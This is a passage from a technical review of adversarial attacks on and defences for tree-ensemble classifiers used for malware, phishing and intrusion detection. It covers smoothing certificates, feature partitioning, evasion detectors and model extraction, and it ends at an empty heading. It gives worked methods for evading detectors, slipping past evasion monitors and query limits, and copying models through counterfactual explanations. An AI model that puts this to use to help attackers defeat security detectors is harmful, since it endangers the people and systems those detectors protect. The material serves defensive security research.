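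The attack on the detector used PyMetaEngine, a tool that rewrites a program's machine code without changing what the program does. Unlike most of the attacks on feature values, it produces real files. The table gives the share of rewritten malware that each detector caught, first with the rewriting alone and then with random corruption of the features added.

| Feature groups corrupted | Ordinary detector | Smoothed detector |
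|---|---|---|
| None | 99.80% | 99.86% |
| 10% | 94.77% | 99.86% |
| 20% | 91.92% | 99.78% |
| 30% | 87.92% | 99.70% |
| 40% | 84.14% | 99.60% |

(The paper's text gives 86.97% and 99.62% for the last row, which are its results for malware without rewriting.)

The rewriting alone had almost no effect on either detector, probably because most rewritten files kept nearly the same feature values. The ordinary detector became significantly weaker only after the researchers corrupted the features directly, although the paper concludes that rewriting has this effect. That corruption was random and resembled the noise in the smoothed detector's training data. The researchers did not search for changes that would defeat the smoothed detector, with or without a surrogate.

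The certificate has a more serious fault. Giri and colleagues compute the radius as σΦ⁻¹(p), but that formula requires normally distributed noise on every feature. In their copies, only about 8% of the features get noise, while 72% are unchanged and the rest are set to zero.

A simple case shows how the formula can fail. Suppose a detector flags any program in which one particular feature exceeds 0.500, and a malicious program has a value of 0.501. The detector labels as malicious all of the 72% of copies in which the feature is unaltered, and about half of the 8% in which it has noise. That makes p about 0.76, and the formula gives a radius of 0.21. But lowering the feature by 0.002 flips the labels of all the unaltered copies, which changes the detector's overall answer. The published radii therefore don't guarantee anything about the LightGBM detector.

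Dropping groups could support a valid certificate if the detector dropped far more of them. Changing a group doesn't affect the copies that leave it out. But with 20% of the groups dropped, an altered group still appears in 80% of the copies, enough to overturn even a unanimous vote. If each copy kept only 10 of 48 groups, about 62% of the copies would leave out both groups in any given pair. If more than 88% of the copies then voted "malicious", no change confined to two groups could reverse the result. However, the detector would have to work with about a fifth of its features, and its accuracy would then be unknown.

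The experiment also can't show whether the vote helped. The smoothed detector was trained on noisy data and votes over 50 copies, and the researchers tested only the two changes together. Running the noise-trained detector once on each program, without a vote, would show how much the training achieves alone. The training may well explain most of the gain, since it prepared the model for missing and noisy features. If so, the owner could get nearly the same resistance to random corruption with a fiftieth of the computation.

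Another possible explanation is that the model learned to treat corruption itself as a sign of malware, because the training set contained noisy copies of malicious programs only. This effect seems to have been small, because in a test that included benign programs, the smoothed detector's precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) fell only from 99.75% on clean features to 99.02% with 40% of the groups corrupted.

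### Surrogate attacks on a smoothed model

Like the certificates from robust training, a valid smoothing certificate covers surrogate attacks. Beyond the certified radius, smoothing may help the attacker. Unlike the plain forest's output, the smoothed forest's winning probability changes gradually as the input moves. An attacker who sees the vote shares can estimate which features matter, and a neural network can approximate a smooth function more easily than a set of boxes. With ε = 0.15, FGSM on an accurate surrogate would produce (0.40, 0.43, 0.75). The forest classifies only 36% of this input's noisy copies as malicious, so the attack on the smoothed forest succeeds.

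None of the studies of smoothed trees tested an attack of this kind. The nearest experiment, in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), used a tree ensemble (XGBoost) as the surrogate rather than the target, which was a smoothed detector based on a large language model. At σ = 0.25, the share of correctly classified traffic that survived the attack was higher than the certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. The researchers attribute the gap to using only 200 noisy copies, which makes the certified bound cautious.

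Part of the gap arises because certified accuracy counts ordinary errors and abstentions as failures, while the survival rate leaves out inputs that the detector already got wrong. The attack may also have been weak, because PGD has no useful gradient to follow on an XGBoost model. Finally, the attack had an L∞ budget and the certificate an L2 radius of the same numerical size, so many of the altered inputs could lie outside the certified region.

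## Does it help to spread the decision over more features and different models?

Smoothing works with an existing ensemble, but the owner can also rebuild the ensemble so that no small set of features controls most of the votes. If each tree uses its own features, an attacker who changes only a few features affects only a few trees. This doesn't stop FGSM, which changes every feature. Combining different types of model is a less certain defence, because the models may all depend on the same easily changed features. In a 2026 phishing study, the median effort needed to evade detection was the same for all four types of model tested.

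### One group of features per tree

*Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (2020) introduced the Feature Partitioned Forest, which assumes an attacker who can change up to b features by any amount. The algorithm randomly divides the features into 2b + 1 groups of nearly equal size and trains one tree on each group. Changing b features can alter at most b votes, because at least b + 1 trees, a majority, still receive the same values as before.

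The forest therefore stays right if every tree was right before the attack. For each tree that was already wrong, the forest can withstand one fewer change. With seven groups (b = 3), the guarantee depends on the vote as follows.

| Trees right before the attack | Trees wrong before the attack | Changed features the forest withstands |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |

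The three-tree forest already has this structure, with b = 1. All three trees vote malicious on the input (0.55, 0.58, 0.90), so if the attacker sets any one feature to zero, the forest still classifies it as malicious by two votes to one. Changing two features is enough to evade the forest. A malicious file at (0.45, 0.58, 0.90) starts with one wrong vote, so the attacker can evade the forest by lowering x2 alone.

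The guarantee doesn't cover FGSM, which fooled this forest in the first worked attack by lowering all three features.

Trees that use only a fraction of the features are often inaccurate, so the algorithm repeats the random division r times and lets all r(2b + 1) trees vote. Each feature appears in at most r trees. With b = 2 and r = 60, the forest has 300 trees, and changing two features can affect at most 120 of them. The forest's vote stays correct after any two features change, as long as fewer than 30 trees (10%) were already wrong.

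Planning for a stronger attacker lets the ensemble tolerate more trees that are wrong before the attack. With b = 5 and 27 rounds, changing two features affects at most 54 of the 297 trees, so the majority vote stays correct even if 94 trees (32%) were already wrong. But each tree can then learn from only an eleventh of the features.

### How partitioned forests performed

In the journal version, Calzavara and colleagues (2021) compared the method with an ordinary forest and with the *random subspace* method, which gives each tree a random subset of the features. Those subsets can overlap, so the random subspace method offers no guarantee. They tuned each method separately for each number of changed features and attacked it by exhaustive search. The table gives accuracy under attack.

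| Dataset and features changed | Ordinary forest | Random subspaces | Partitioned forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, 1 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 86.1% |
| Wine, 2 | 38.9% | 72.2% | 75.0% |
| Wine, 3 | 0.0% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Breast cancer, 1 | 87.7% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Breast cancer, 2 | 84.2% | 83.3% | 85.1% |
| Breast cancer, 3 | 61.4% | 65.8% | 81.6% |
| Spambase, 1 | 76.6% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| Spambase, 2 | 44.9% | 73.6% | 78.2% |

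The test sets for wine and breast cancer have only about 36 and 114 examples. On these datasets, the partitioned forest leads the closest alternative by at most one example when one or two features are changed. Its advantage is clear with three changes. On Spambase it is also clear with two, where the partitioned forest classified about 40 more emails correctly than random subspaces did. Random subspaces still achieved much of the improvement over the ordinary forest, so limiting each tree to a few features helps even when the feature groups overlap.

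The wine data have only 13 features, and seven of them carry 90% of the importance in an ordinary forest, so changing three features can affect much of the useful information. A model that predicted the same class for every wine would score about 74% under any attack, well above the partitioned forest's 61%.

On Spambase, the partitioned forest tuned for two changes was 86.6% accurate on unmodified emails, compared with 90.2% for the ordinary forest. Under attack, Chen and colleagues' robust splitting did much worse than either, with 43.3% accuracy when one feature was changed. An attacker who can move a feature any distance can push every training point across every threshold, so robust splitting provides no basis for choosing one split over another.

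### An approximate certificate

Exhaustive search on the breast-cancer data took about an hour per example when the attacker could change three features. Calzavara and colleagues therefore developed a lower bound on accuracy under attack that is fast to compute. They assume that a tree votes wrongly whenever the attacker changes a feature on the input's path in the direction that could send the input down another branch.

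For each feature, the algorithm counts how many correct trees an increase could affect and how many a decrease could affect, and keeps the larger count. It then adds the b largest counts. If the total is less than the number of votes the attacker must flip, no attack can succeed. In the three-tree forest, each count is 1 and the attacker must flip two votes, so the bound certifies the malicious input against one change but not two.

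On the breast-cancer data, the bound matched the exact accuracy of forests built with b = 4 when the attacker could change up to three features. But it becomes useless when the attacker can change more features than the forest was built for. With b = 2 and three changes, the forest was still 64.9% accurate, while the bound was zero.

The fast bound took about 3 milliseconds per example and settled 80% of the examples. Using exhaustive search only for the cases that faster checks could not settle reduced the average time from an hour to 36 seconds.

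### What the trees lose

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, trained a separate model on each group of features, using boosted trees for tabular data. Their certificate for each input is half the vote gap, rounded down, the same rule used in the table for seven trees. It also holds if the attacker has altered the same features throughout the training data.

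The tabular tasks were predicting temperatures to within 3°C and house prices to within 15%. Accuracy on the weather data fell from 85.3% to 76.1% as the median certificate rose from one feature to four. On house prices, it fell from 84.6% to 65.5% as the median rose from one feature to three. A version of smoothing that hides random features reached a median of only one feature on each task, with accuracies of 75.2% on the weather data and 67.2% on house prices.

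Part of the accuracy is lost because no tree can learn interactions between features in different groups. Hammoudeh and Lowd also considered overlapping groups, which preserve more of these interactions, but computing the exact guarantee for them is NP-hard in general.

Random groups also work poorly for real files, because one edit can change many features. Adding bytes to a program, for example, changes both its size and its byte statistics. If those features are in different groups, the edit affects several trees, and a certificate for three features may not cover even one edit. The owner could group all features that depend on the same part of the file, so that the certificate covers a number of altered parts instead of altered features. However, this leaves fewer groups, and a group built from uninformative parts may produce a poor tree.

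### Keeping thresholds apart

When the attacker can change every feature but only slightly, the trees don't need completely separate features. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, let trees share a feature if their thresholds on it are far apart. They call an ensemble *large-spread* for a budget ε if any two thresholds v and v′ on the same feature in different trees satisfy

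|v − v′| > 2ε.

The attacker can move a value x anywhere between x − ε and x + ε, a range of width 2ε. That range can't contain thresholds from two different trees, so for any given input, changing a feature can affect at most one tree.

Trees A and B from the earlier certificate example, with thresholds of 0.50 and 0.60 on x1, violate this condition at ε = 0.1. If B's threshold were 0.75, no value of x1 would be within 0.1 of both thresholds.

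In a large-spread forest, attacks on different trees use different features, so the attacker can combine them freely. This makes exact verification simple:

1. For each tree, find the smallest change that leads the input to a leaf with the wrong class.
2. Sort the trees by the size of this change and take just enough of the easiest ones to form a majority.
3. Combine their changes. In L∞ the total is the largest of them, in L0 it is their sum, and in L2 it is the square root of the sum of their squares.

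The three-tree forest is large-spread for any budget because its trees share no features. Its trees need changes of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.40 to flip. Flipping the two easiest takes an L∞ distance of 0.08 and an L2 distance of √(0.05² + 0.08²) ≈ 0.094, which match the results of exact evasion search.

Training such a forest is harder than checking it. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues first tried picking compatible trees from an ordinary forest, but on their datasets any two trees conflicted, because most trees reuse the best features and often the same thresholds. Their algorithm starts with an ordinary forest that has more trees than it needs, and repeatedly adds the tree with the fewest conflicting features to the new forest. It moves conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts and discards the tree if conflicts remain after a set number of attempts. If there are many features, the owner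 can first divide them into groups and build a smaller large-spread forest on each group.

The table compares forests of 101 trees at the largest L∞ budget tested. It gives a range where the verifier for ordinary forests ran out of time on some inputs.

| Task and ε | Clean, ordinary | Clean, large-spread | Under attack, ordinary | Under attack, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images, 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
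| Digits 2 and 6, 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| Malware, 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Web spam, 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

The image results are excellent, but the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is much worse on the two security tasks. The spam detector lost nine points of clean accuracy and gained one point of robustness. The malware detector gained ten points under attack, but its error rate on ordinary files rose from 2% to 12%. It also relied more on categorical features, which an attack limited to small numerical changes can't alter but a malware author might.

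Verifying the large-spread digit forest on the whole test set took 129 seconds. The verifier for ordinary forests took 22,220 seconds with a limit of two minutes per image, and still left 168 images undecided.

The condition becomes very restrictive at larger budgets. Alevcan and colleagues attacked a malware forest with ε = 0.15 standard deviations. To meet the condition there, thresholds on the same feature in different trees would have to be more than 0.3 standard deviations apart. If a feature's useful values span six standard deviations, at most 20 trees could use it. With 30 features and 200 trees, each tree could use only three features on average. An owner would probably have to use far fewer trees or accept a large loss of accuracy.

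### Large-spread boosting

Boosted trees add scores instead of votes, so the attacker must consider how much each tree's score changes as well as how far the input has to move. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) shows that verifying large-spread boosted ensembles remains fast for L∞ attacks. The attacker can use the full budget on every feature at once, so the worst total is exactly the sum of each tree's worst score. Andriushchenko and Hein used the same sum as a conservative bound for ordinary boosted trees.

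For L0, L1 and L2 attacks, the changes aimed at different trees all count toward one limit on total distance. The attacker has to choose the set of changes that does the most damage within that limit, which is a version of the knapsack problem and is NP-hard. In practice, dynamic programming solves it quickly if the distances are rounded to a limited number of values.

Training is simpler than for forests. Whenever LightGBM chooses a threshold for one tree, the modified algorithm bars later trees from using nearby thresholds on the same feature. For L0 attacks, no distance between thresholds is large enough, so trees can't share features and the method becomes feature partitioning with boosting.

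Clean accuracy did not fall measurably for L∞ budgets, and fell by at most three percentage points for other budgets. The researchers suggest that boosting works better under the restriction because each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. On the digits, the large-spread model kept 96% accuracy with any three pixels changed, while the ordinary model kept between 23% and 65%. But robustness is only a by-product of the method, and on clothing images at the largest L1 budget, the large-spread model was less robust (66%) than the ordinary one (72%).

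### Mixing different types of model

Security researchers often recommend combining different types of model to defend against transfer attacks, as Alevcan and colleagues did after attacking the malware forest. These researchers hope that an input fitted to one model's weaknesses will fail against a model with different weaknesses.

For example, the owner of the three-tree forest could add a linear model that flags any file with x1 + x2 + x3 above 1.5, and raise an alarm if either model flags the file. The evasion (0.45, 0.48, 0.90) still evades the forest, but its features add up to 1.83, so the linear model flags it. The smallest L∞ change that evades both models is 0.177, up from 0.08 for the forest alone.

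The attacker can find such a change with the old surrogate. FGSM on that surrogate already lowers every feature, and with ε = 0.18 it produces (0.37, 0.40, 0.72), which evades both models. If the linear model had a different weak direction, the attacker could still train a new surrogate on the combined detector's output, since the attack only requires labels.

The linear model also causes false alarms, such as one on a harmless file at (0.40, 0.40, 0.75). The plain forest would flag this file too if a single malicious vote were enough to raise an alarm, and that rule would increase the smallest evasion to 0.40 without a second model. A fair test of a mixed ensemble therefore compares it with its best member at the same false-alarm rate. The owner should also record how often one altered input evades several members at once, because adding models achieves little if they fail together.

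In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) attacked a whole ensemble whose members used different features but the same type of model. Their method, RESSAP, ranks features by how important they are to an existing model and by how little that model's accuracy changes when a small amount of noise is added to them. It trains each member on a different set of highly ranked features, with noise added to the training data, and answers each query using about a third of the members, chosen at random.

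The attacker searched for evasions by querying the deployed ensemble. The table shows results for the complete method, versions with one part removed, and the original model, a support vector machine.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 94.2% | 100% |
| RESSAP | 96.5% | 32.5% |
| Without the random draw | 96.5% | 35.6% |
| Without added noise | 97.2% | 36.8% |
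| Without feature selection | 91.7% | 51.5% |

Most of the protection remained without the random draw. But the attack was designed for classifiers in which one of the two classes forms a convex region, and it used binary search, which random answers can disrupt. An attack that repeated its queries or used a surrogate might do much better, but the researchers tested neither. The data were also artificial, with 600 points and ten features. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare RESSAP with other robust methods.

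RESSAP does nearly the opposite of feature partitioning. Half of its members use the top features from the same ranking, so the highest-ranked feature appears in at least half of the ensemble. An attacker who can change that feature freely could affect many of the votes.

### Features that are cheap to change

Partitioning treats all features as equally easy to change, but a phisher can replace a certificate much faster than a web domain can age. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, measured how much these differences matter using data from 11,055 websites. Each site has 30 features, each set to −1 (suspicious), 0 (neutral) or 1 (legitimate), and the attacker can only raise these values.

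Each one-step increase in a feature has an effort score. The score is 1, representing up to a day of work, for features of the page itself, such as its links and certificate. It is 4, representing several weeks, for features such as domain age and traffic. The researchers used exact search to find the evasion with the lowest total effort score for each of 300 phishing sites that all four of their models had detected.

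| Model | Clean accuracy | Median cost of evasion | Share of changes made to the three most-changed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.7% | 2 | 96% |
| Random Forest | 95.0% | 2 | 84% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 95.3% | 2 | 89% |
| XGBoost | 96.5% | 2 | 82% |

An attacker can change one page feature from suspicious to legitimate at a cost of 2, for example by installing a free certificate. The results are discouraging for mixed ensembles, because changing the model type didn't raise the median cost and the models' weaknesses were concentrated in a few features. But the researchers attacked each model separately, so the results don't show how often a single change would fool all four.

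Allagan and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the cost of changing features rather than on the complexity of the model. Their supporting theorem shows only that if at least half of the detected sites are one cheapest change away from evasion, the median cost of evasion can't exceed the cost of that change. Whether that many sites are so close to evasion depends on the model. A forest with the 30 features split into seven groups would withstand any three changes to a site that all its trees detected, whatever those changes cost. It is unknown how many phishing sites all the trees would detect, and there might be few if the features that are cheap to change are also the most informative.

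### Dropping features or protecting them

Allagan and colleagues also trained the models on eight features, most of them expensive to change. The forest's accuracy on ordinary sites fell from 95.0% to 90.0%, but the median cost of evasion stayed at 2. The reduced set still included the certificate feature, and 97% of the cheapest attacks on the forest started by changing it.

The reduced set helped only when the researchers also prevented the attacker from making the expensive features look fully legitimate. For the forest and the two boosted models, 17–19% of the sites then could not evade detection within a budget of 18. The median cost for the remaining sites was still 2, and logistic regression did not improve. With all 30 features, the same restriction left every site able to evade detection.

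The sites that resisted evasion already had certificates that looked legitimate, so the attacker had no low-cost change left to make there. The researchers report no results for a feature set without low-cost features, which would test this defence most directly. In the closest experiment, they tripled the cost of changing the certificate, and the median cost of evading the eight-feature boosted model rose only from 2 to 3.

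The researchers estimated these costs, and the dataset dates from 2015. The attacks also changed feature values rather than real web pages. Still, the results fit Zaro's suggestion that a network forest resisted surrogate attacks because many of its splits used features outside the attacker's control.

Dropping a feature that is easy to manipulate also helps attackers who make no effort to evade detection, because the feature would have caught some of them. Weighting features, as Yang and Chen do, or accounting during training for how hard each feature is to manipulate, keeps some of the feature's information while making the trees rely on it less. Where possible, the owner can instead make the feature harder to manipulate, for example by taking a domain's age from registration records rather than from the site itself.

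Another option is to keep the full model, train a second one only on features that are hard to change, and raise an alarm if either model does. Easy changes can't alter the second model's answer, so the pair still catches every site that model catches. Unlike with a mixture of model types, the attacker can't easily remove the difference between these two models. The false-alarm rate could be as high as the sum of the two models' rates, and the second model may miss many sites. None of these studies tested such a pair, but an owner could estimate its false alarms and the second model's misses from ordinary test data before building any attack.

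## Can the defender detect evasive inputs or keep the attacker from building a good surrogate?

The owner can protect the ensemble without rebuilding it, either by refusing inputs that look altered or by limiting what its answers reveal. Two detectors designed for tree ensembles caught most altered inputs in at least some tests, but neither was tested against an attacker who knew about it. Limiting the answers slows attacks that need many queries, but does little against an attacker who trains a surrogate on public data and never queries the ensemble.

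### Unusual combinations of leaves

The one-class detector in the malware study looked only at feature values, and it flagged fewer attacked files than unattacked ones. *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2022) instead uses the leaves that an input reaches. Every input reaches one leaf in each tree, and the list of those leaves, called the *output configuration*, determines the prediction. Most possible configurations never occur in the training data. For example, on a housing dataset with eight features and about 20,600 examples, an XGBoost model with only eight trees had 385,214 possible configurations. Devos and colleagues suspected that evasion attacks exploit the configurations missing from the training data, in which the input has moved to leaves that favor the wrong class in some trees but still reaches leaves that fit the right class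 in others.

Their detector computes an *OC-score* for each input.

1. Run the correctly classified training examples through the ensemble and store the leaf that each one reaches in every tree.
2. For a new input, record the predicted class and the leaves.
3. Compare these leaves with those of every stored example of the predicted class, and count the trees in which they differ.
4. Take the smallest count as the score. If it exceeds a threshold, decline to classify the input.

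In the three-tree forest's training data, benign examples lie below all three thresholds and malicious ones lie above them. Only two of the eight leaf configurations therefore occur: all benign or all malicious. The evasion (0.45, 0.48, 0.90) reaches two benign leaves and one malicious leaf, so the forest predicts "benign". Its score is 1 because it differs from every stored benign example in one tree. Training examples score 0, so the detector can flag the evasion, but it would also flag a harmless file at (0.40, 0.40, 0.75).

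For files that this small forest classifies as benign, the detector has the same effect as raising an alarm if even one tree votes malicious. Deeper trees have several leaves that vote the same way, so the score can reveal an unusual combination of leaves even when the vote is unanimous.

Devos and colleagues tested the OC-score on eight datasets, using ordinary forests, XGBoost models and GROOT's robust forests. They altered 500 correctly classified inputs by searching the trees, then mixed them with up to 2,500 ordinary inputs. One batch used the smallest possible L∞ changes, and two others allowed changes of up to two and five times the median smallest change. The OC-score was the best detector overall and performed consistently across the three batches.

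One rival method flagged inputs on which the ensemble was uncertain. It worked for the smallest changes, which barely cross the decision boundary, but often failed for larger ones. On one dataset, the average uncertainty was 0.017 for ordinary inputs, 0.68 for the smallest changes and 0.008 for the largest. An attacker who uses the whole budget to make the surrogate confidently wrong, as Demontis and colleagues recommend, could probably evade such a detector without knowing it exists.

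Computing the OC-score took less than a millisecond per input on every dataset. False alarms are a bigger practical problem than speed. About one input in six was an evasion in most of these tests, but evasions may be much rarer in real traffic. If one input in 1,000 is an evasion, a detector that catches 95% of evasions and flags 5% of ordinary inputs raises about 53 false alarms for every evasion it catches.

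### Regions where the ensemble is wrong

*Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2024) presents Iceman, a system that does most of its computation before deployment. For each labelled example that the ensemble classifies correctly, Iceman uses a verification tool to find every region within a budget ε of the example where the ensemble's answer becomes wrong, and stores the range of each feature in these regions. When a new input arrives, Iceman adds up the importance of the features whose values fall inside the stored ranges and compares the total with a threshold to decide whether someone has altered the input.

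For example, suppose the three-tree forest's training data include a malicious file at (0.60, 0.60, 0.90), and ε is 0.15. The forest misclassifies altered versions of this file when x1 and x2 are both between 0.45 and 0.50 and x3 is between 0.75 and 1.05. The evasion (0.45, 0.48, 0.90) falls within all three ranges.

The researchers tested Iceman on network traffic and on messages from the internal networks of two cars. Each test used equal numbers of altered and unaltered inputs. The table gives the share of all attacks detected, followed by the share of benign inputs wrongly flagged as attacks.

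| Data | GROOT forest | OC-score | Iceman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial-of-service traffic | 100% / 0% | 100% / 67% | 100% / 0% |
| Internet-connected devices | 83% / 11% | 97% / 3% | 99% / 4% |
| Hyundai car | 75% / 0% | 96% / 0% | 100% / 2% |
| Ford car | 94% / 89% | 50% / 26% | 100% / 0% |

The first row is probably weak evidence about evasion. The paper reports 7,552 false alarms on that dataset before Iceman corrected them, and the test used roughly 7,000 altered inputs, so nearly all of those inputs were probably benign flows altered to look like attacks. The OC-score's results match those of a detector that missed all of these flows.

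The Ford data had no such false alarms, so its roughly 2,000 altered inputs were presumably all evasions. Iceman detected essentially all of them, while the OC-score system missed half.

These results are probably optimistic for a real deployment. The researchers built the stored regions for the same budgets that the attacks used, which were only 0.0001 to 0.005 of a feature's range. They also tuned both detectors' thresholds for the best detection performance and do not describe using separate data to do so.

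Iceman was 5 to 115 times faster than the OC-score. Building its regions took 33 to 155 minutes per dataset, but the owner only needs to do this when the model changes. The comparison used the OC-score's full set of stored examples, although Devos and colleagues had found that a much smaller set worked almost as well and could be faster. Since both methods can be quick, the difference matters mainly for systems with very heavy traffic.

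### Attackers who know about the detector

Neither study tested an adaptive attack, and Devos and colleagues acknowledge that their detector may inspire new attacks. In the three-tree forest, for example, an attacker would have to flip all three trees instead of two to evade both the forest and the OC-score. FGSM on the original surrogate does this when ε is 0.40, producing (0.15, 0.18, 0.50), which reaches the same leaves as ordinary benign files.

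With ε = 0.15, FGSM produces (0.40, 0.43, 0.75). The first two values are now below the stored ranges because the attacker's file started closer to the thresholds than the training file did. Iceman could miss this evasion, depending on the features' weights, but the OC-score would still flag it.

An owner can measure the worst case for the OC-score by extending exact evasion search. The search already has a 0-or-1 variable for each leaf. In an ensemble of M trees, the number of trees in which the altered input differs from a stored example is

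M − (the sum of the variables for the stored example's leaves).

This expression is linear, so the owner can require it to stay within the detector's threshold for at least one stored example. The solver then looks for the smallest change that evades both the ensemble and the detector. Using fewer stored examples would make the search easier.

Iceman could also give the attacker another way to avoid notice, because it marks some attack alerts as likely false positives and lowers their priority. An attacker might alter malicious traffic until it resembles benign traffic that someone has disguised as an attack. The ensemble would still raise an alert, but analysts might not look at it for some time.

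An attacker who can see refusals can treat them as another label and train a surrogate to help avoid them. The defender would reveal less by sending those inputs to a slower check without telling the sender.

### What each kind of answer reveals

How quickly an attacker can learn about a forest depends on what the forest returns. Suppose the attacker knows that the three-tree forest has one threshold per feature, somewhere between 0 and 1. If the forest returns only labels, the attacker can set x2 to 0 and x3 to 1, so that tree 1's vote determines the label. The attacker can then locate the x1 threshold to within 0.001 in ten queries, since each query halves the remaining range. The same procedure works for the other two features.

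| Answer to each query | Queries needed to find all three thresholds |
|---|---|
| Label only | 30, to within 0.001 |
| Label and the leaf reached in each tree | 10, to within 0.001 |
| Label and the nearest input with a different label | As few as 2, exactly |

Leaf identifiers help the attacker because each query can halve the range for all three features at once. *BarkBeetle* (2025), a paper on stealing decision trees by inducing faults, describes an earlier attack that uses these identifiers on a single tree. The attacker submits a random input, works out which changes keep it in the same leaf, and designs queries to reach unvisited leaves. Repeating this reveals the entire tree.

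In the last row, the nearest input with a different label is a counterfactual explanation. For the malicious input (0.55, 0.58, 0.90), the nearest benign input is (0.50, 0.50, 0.90), which reveals two thresholds and is also the smallest L2 evasion. If a service returns the nearest counterfactual for any input, an attacker doesn't need a surrogate, because one query returns the same evasion that an exact search would find.

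### Copying an ensemble exactly

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, use such explanations to copy a whole tree ensemble.

1. Treat the entire input space as one box and query its centre.
2. Ask for the nearest input inside the box that gets a different label.
3. Each feature that differs reveals a threshold. Split the box at those thresholds and repeat the process on the pieces.
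4. If the service finds no such input, give the whole box a single label.

When no boxes remain, the copy matches the original on every possible input. The attacker can also stop early and use an approximate copy.

In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the product of the threshold counts for each feature. For one threshold on each of three features, the paper's formula gives at most 15 queries. With ten thresholds on each of 30 features, there could be 11³⁰ boxes, or about 10³¹, which is too many to query. Real ensembles may need far fewer queries because neighbouring boxes often have the same label. The method also requires a service that always finds the nearest counterfactual and lets the attacker restrict the search to a chosen box.

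A surrogate attack needs much less than an exact copy of the model. *BarkBeetle* distinguishes three goals for someone copying a model: identical answers on nearly all inputs, close imitation, and equal accuracy on the task. The surrogate in the malware study didn't achieve even equal accuracy, so preventing exact copying doesn't prevent transfer attacks.

### Hiding scores and limiting queries

If the owner returns labels without scores, the attacker can't see whether a change has brought an input closer to the boundary. In the network-traffic experiment by Rajhans and Khawarey, Square Attack, which needs scores, did far more damage to the forest than HopSkipJump, which needs only labels. Hiding scores would have blocked the stronger attack, though a better label-only attack might narrow the gap. Labels are also enough to train a surrogate, as MalGAN showed.

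A limit on queries affects every attack that learns from the target's answers. At 100 queries a day per account, a search that needs 150 queries takes two days per input. If the owner also adds noise to the answers, and the attacker needs 15,000 queries to average it out, the search takes five months. But an attacker with 50 accounts would finish in three days. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) expects rate limits to stop most query-based attacks but does not test this.

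The owner could also look for unusual query patterns. An attacker searching for a threshold sends a series of nearly identical inputs, with one value moving closer to a point where the answer changes. The owner could store recent queries and flag accounts that send many similar inputs. This might also detect Papernot and colleagues' method for improving a surrogate, which submits slightly shifted copies of earlier inputs.

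However, an attacker can spread a search over many accounts or mix it with ordinary queries. Training a surrogate on the target's answers to real files may produce no suspicious query pattern. None of these studies tested a query monitor on a tree ensemble, so its detection and false alarm rates are unknown.

### Surrogates that need no queries

Query limits and monitoring can't stop an attacker who builds a surrogate without querying the target, as Demontis and colleagues did. In their digit experiment, the target and the full-size surrogates were each trained on 5,900 images. When the researchers cut the surrogates' training data to a fifth, about 1,180 images, attacks from the simpler surrogates still transferred about as well.

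They found that simple, strongly regularised surrogates usually worked best. Regularisation discourages a model from fitting every detail of its training data. A complex surrogate's loss changes sharply between nearby inputs, and also changes when the surrogate is trained on a different sample. The attack may therefore find an input that fools only that surrogate. A simpler model follows the broad pattern in the data, which the target has probably learned too.

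The availability of similar data may therefore matter more to the owner than the number of queries. An attacker can find labelled malware in public collections but may struggle to find a bank's records of fraudulent payments. Keeping the training data private helps only if the attacker can't find a good substitute. It also doesn't protect a forest whose predictions are freely available, because the attacker can use them to label other data.

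*Tabular foundation models* make surrogates easier to build. These large neural networks have already been trained on many artificial tables. They can make predictions for a new task without further training when given labelled examples along with the input. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* used two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, as surrogates and compared them with five ordinary neural networks, whose settings came from a search over 100 configurations.

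The table shows the share of positive cases that each target still classified correctly. The last column gives the result for whichever ordinary network transferred best.

| Data and target | No attack | TabPFNv2 | TabICL | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, forest | 64.6% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 6.5% |
| Credit, XGBoost | 67.9% | 32.7% | 36.8% | 10.2% |
| Web addresses, forest | 95.9% | 82.2% | 86.5% | 76.3% |
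| Web addresses, XGBoost | 97.4% | 53.1% | 61.3% | 46.6% |
| Hospital patients, forest | 49.3% | 29.0% | 27.7% | 11.9% |
| Hospital patients, XGBoost | 80.4% | 57.3% | 56.7% | 60.8% |

The foundation models weakened every target, but an ordinary network did more damage in five of the six cases. Foundation models are mainly convenient, because an attacker can use them without training a network or tuning its settings. An attacker who doesn't know which ordinary network will transfer best might also prefer them. On the credit data, the forest still classified 55.4% of positive cases correctly against the worst ordinary surrogate, but only 6.5% against the best.

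The attacker in this experiment had a large budget and examples from the target's own training set. With less data, foundation models may make weaker surrogates. When the researchers used one copy of TabPFNv2 to attack another on the credit data, the target kept only 9.2% when both had the same examples, but 46.0% when the surrogate had a tenth of them. They didn't repeat this test on forests.

Surprisingly, on the credit data, the best surrogate reduced the forest's score to 6.5%, while attacking the forest directly reduced it only to 27.5%. The direct attack had no gradient and relied on a limited search, whereas the surrogate supplied useful directions for changing the inputs. An owner who tests a forest only with a direct heuristic attack can therefore overestimate its resistance to surrogate-based attacks.

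### Attacks with no surrogate

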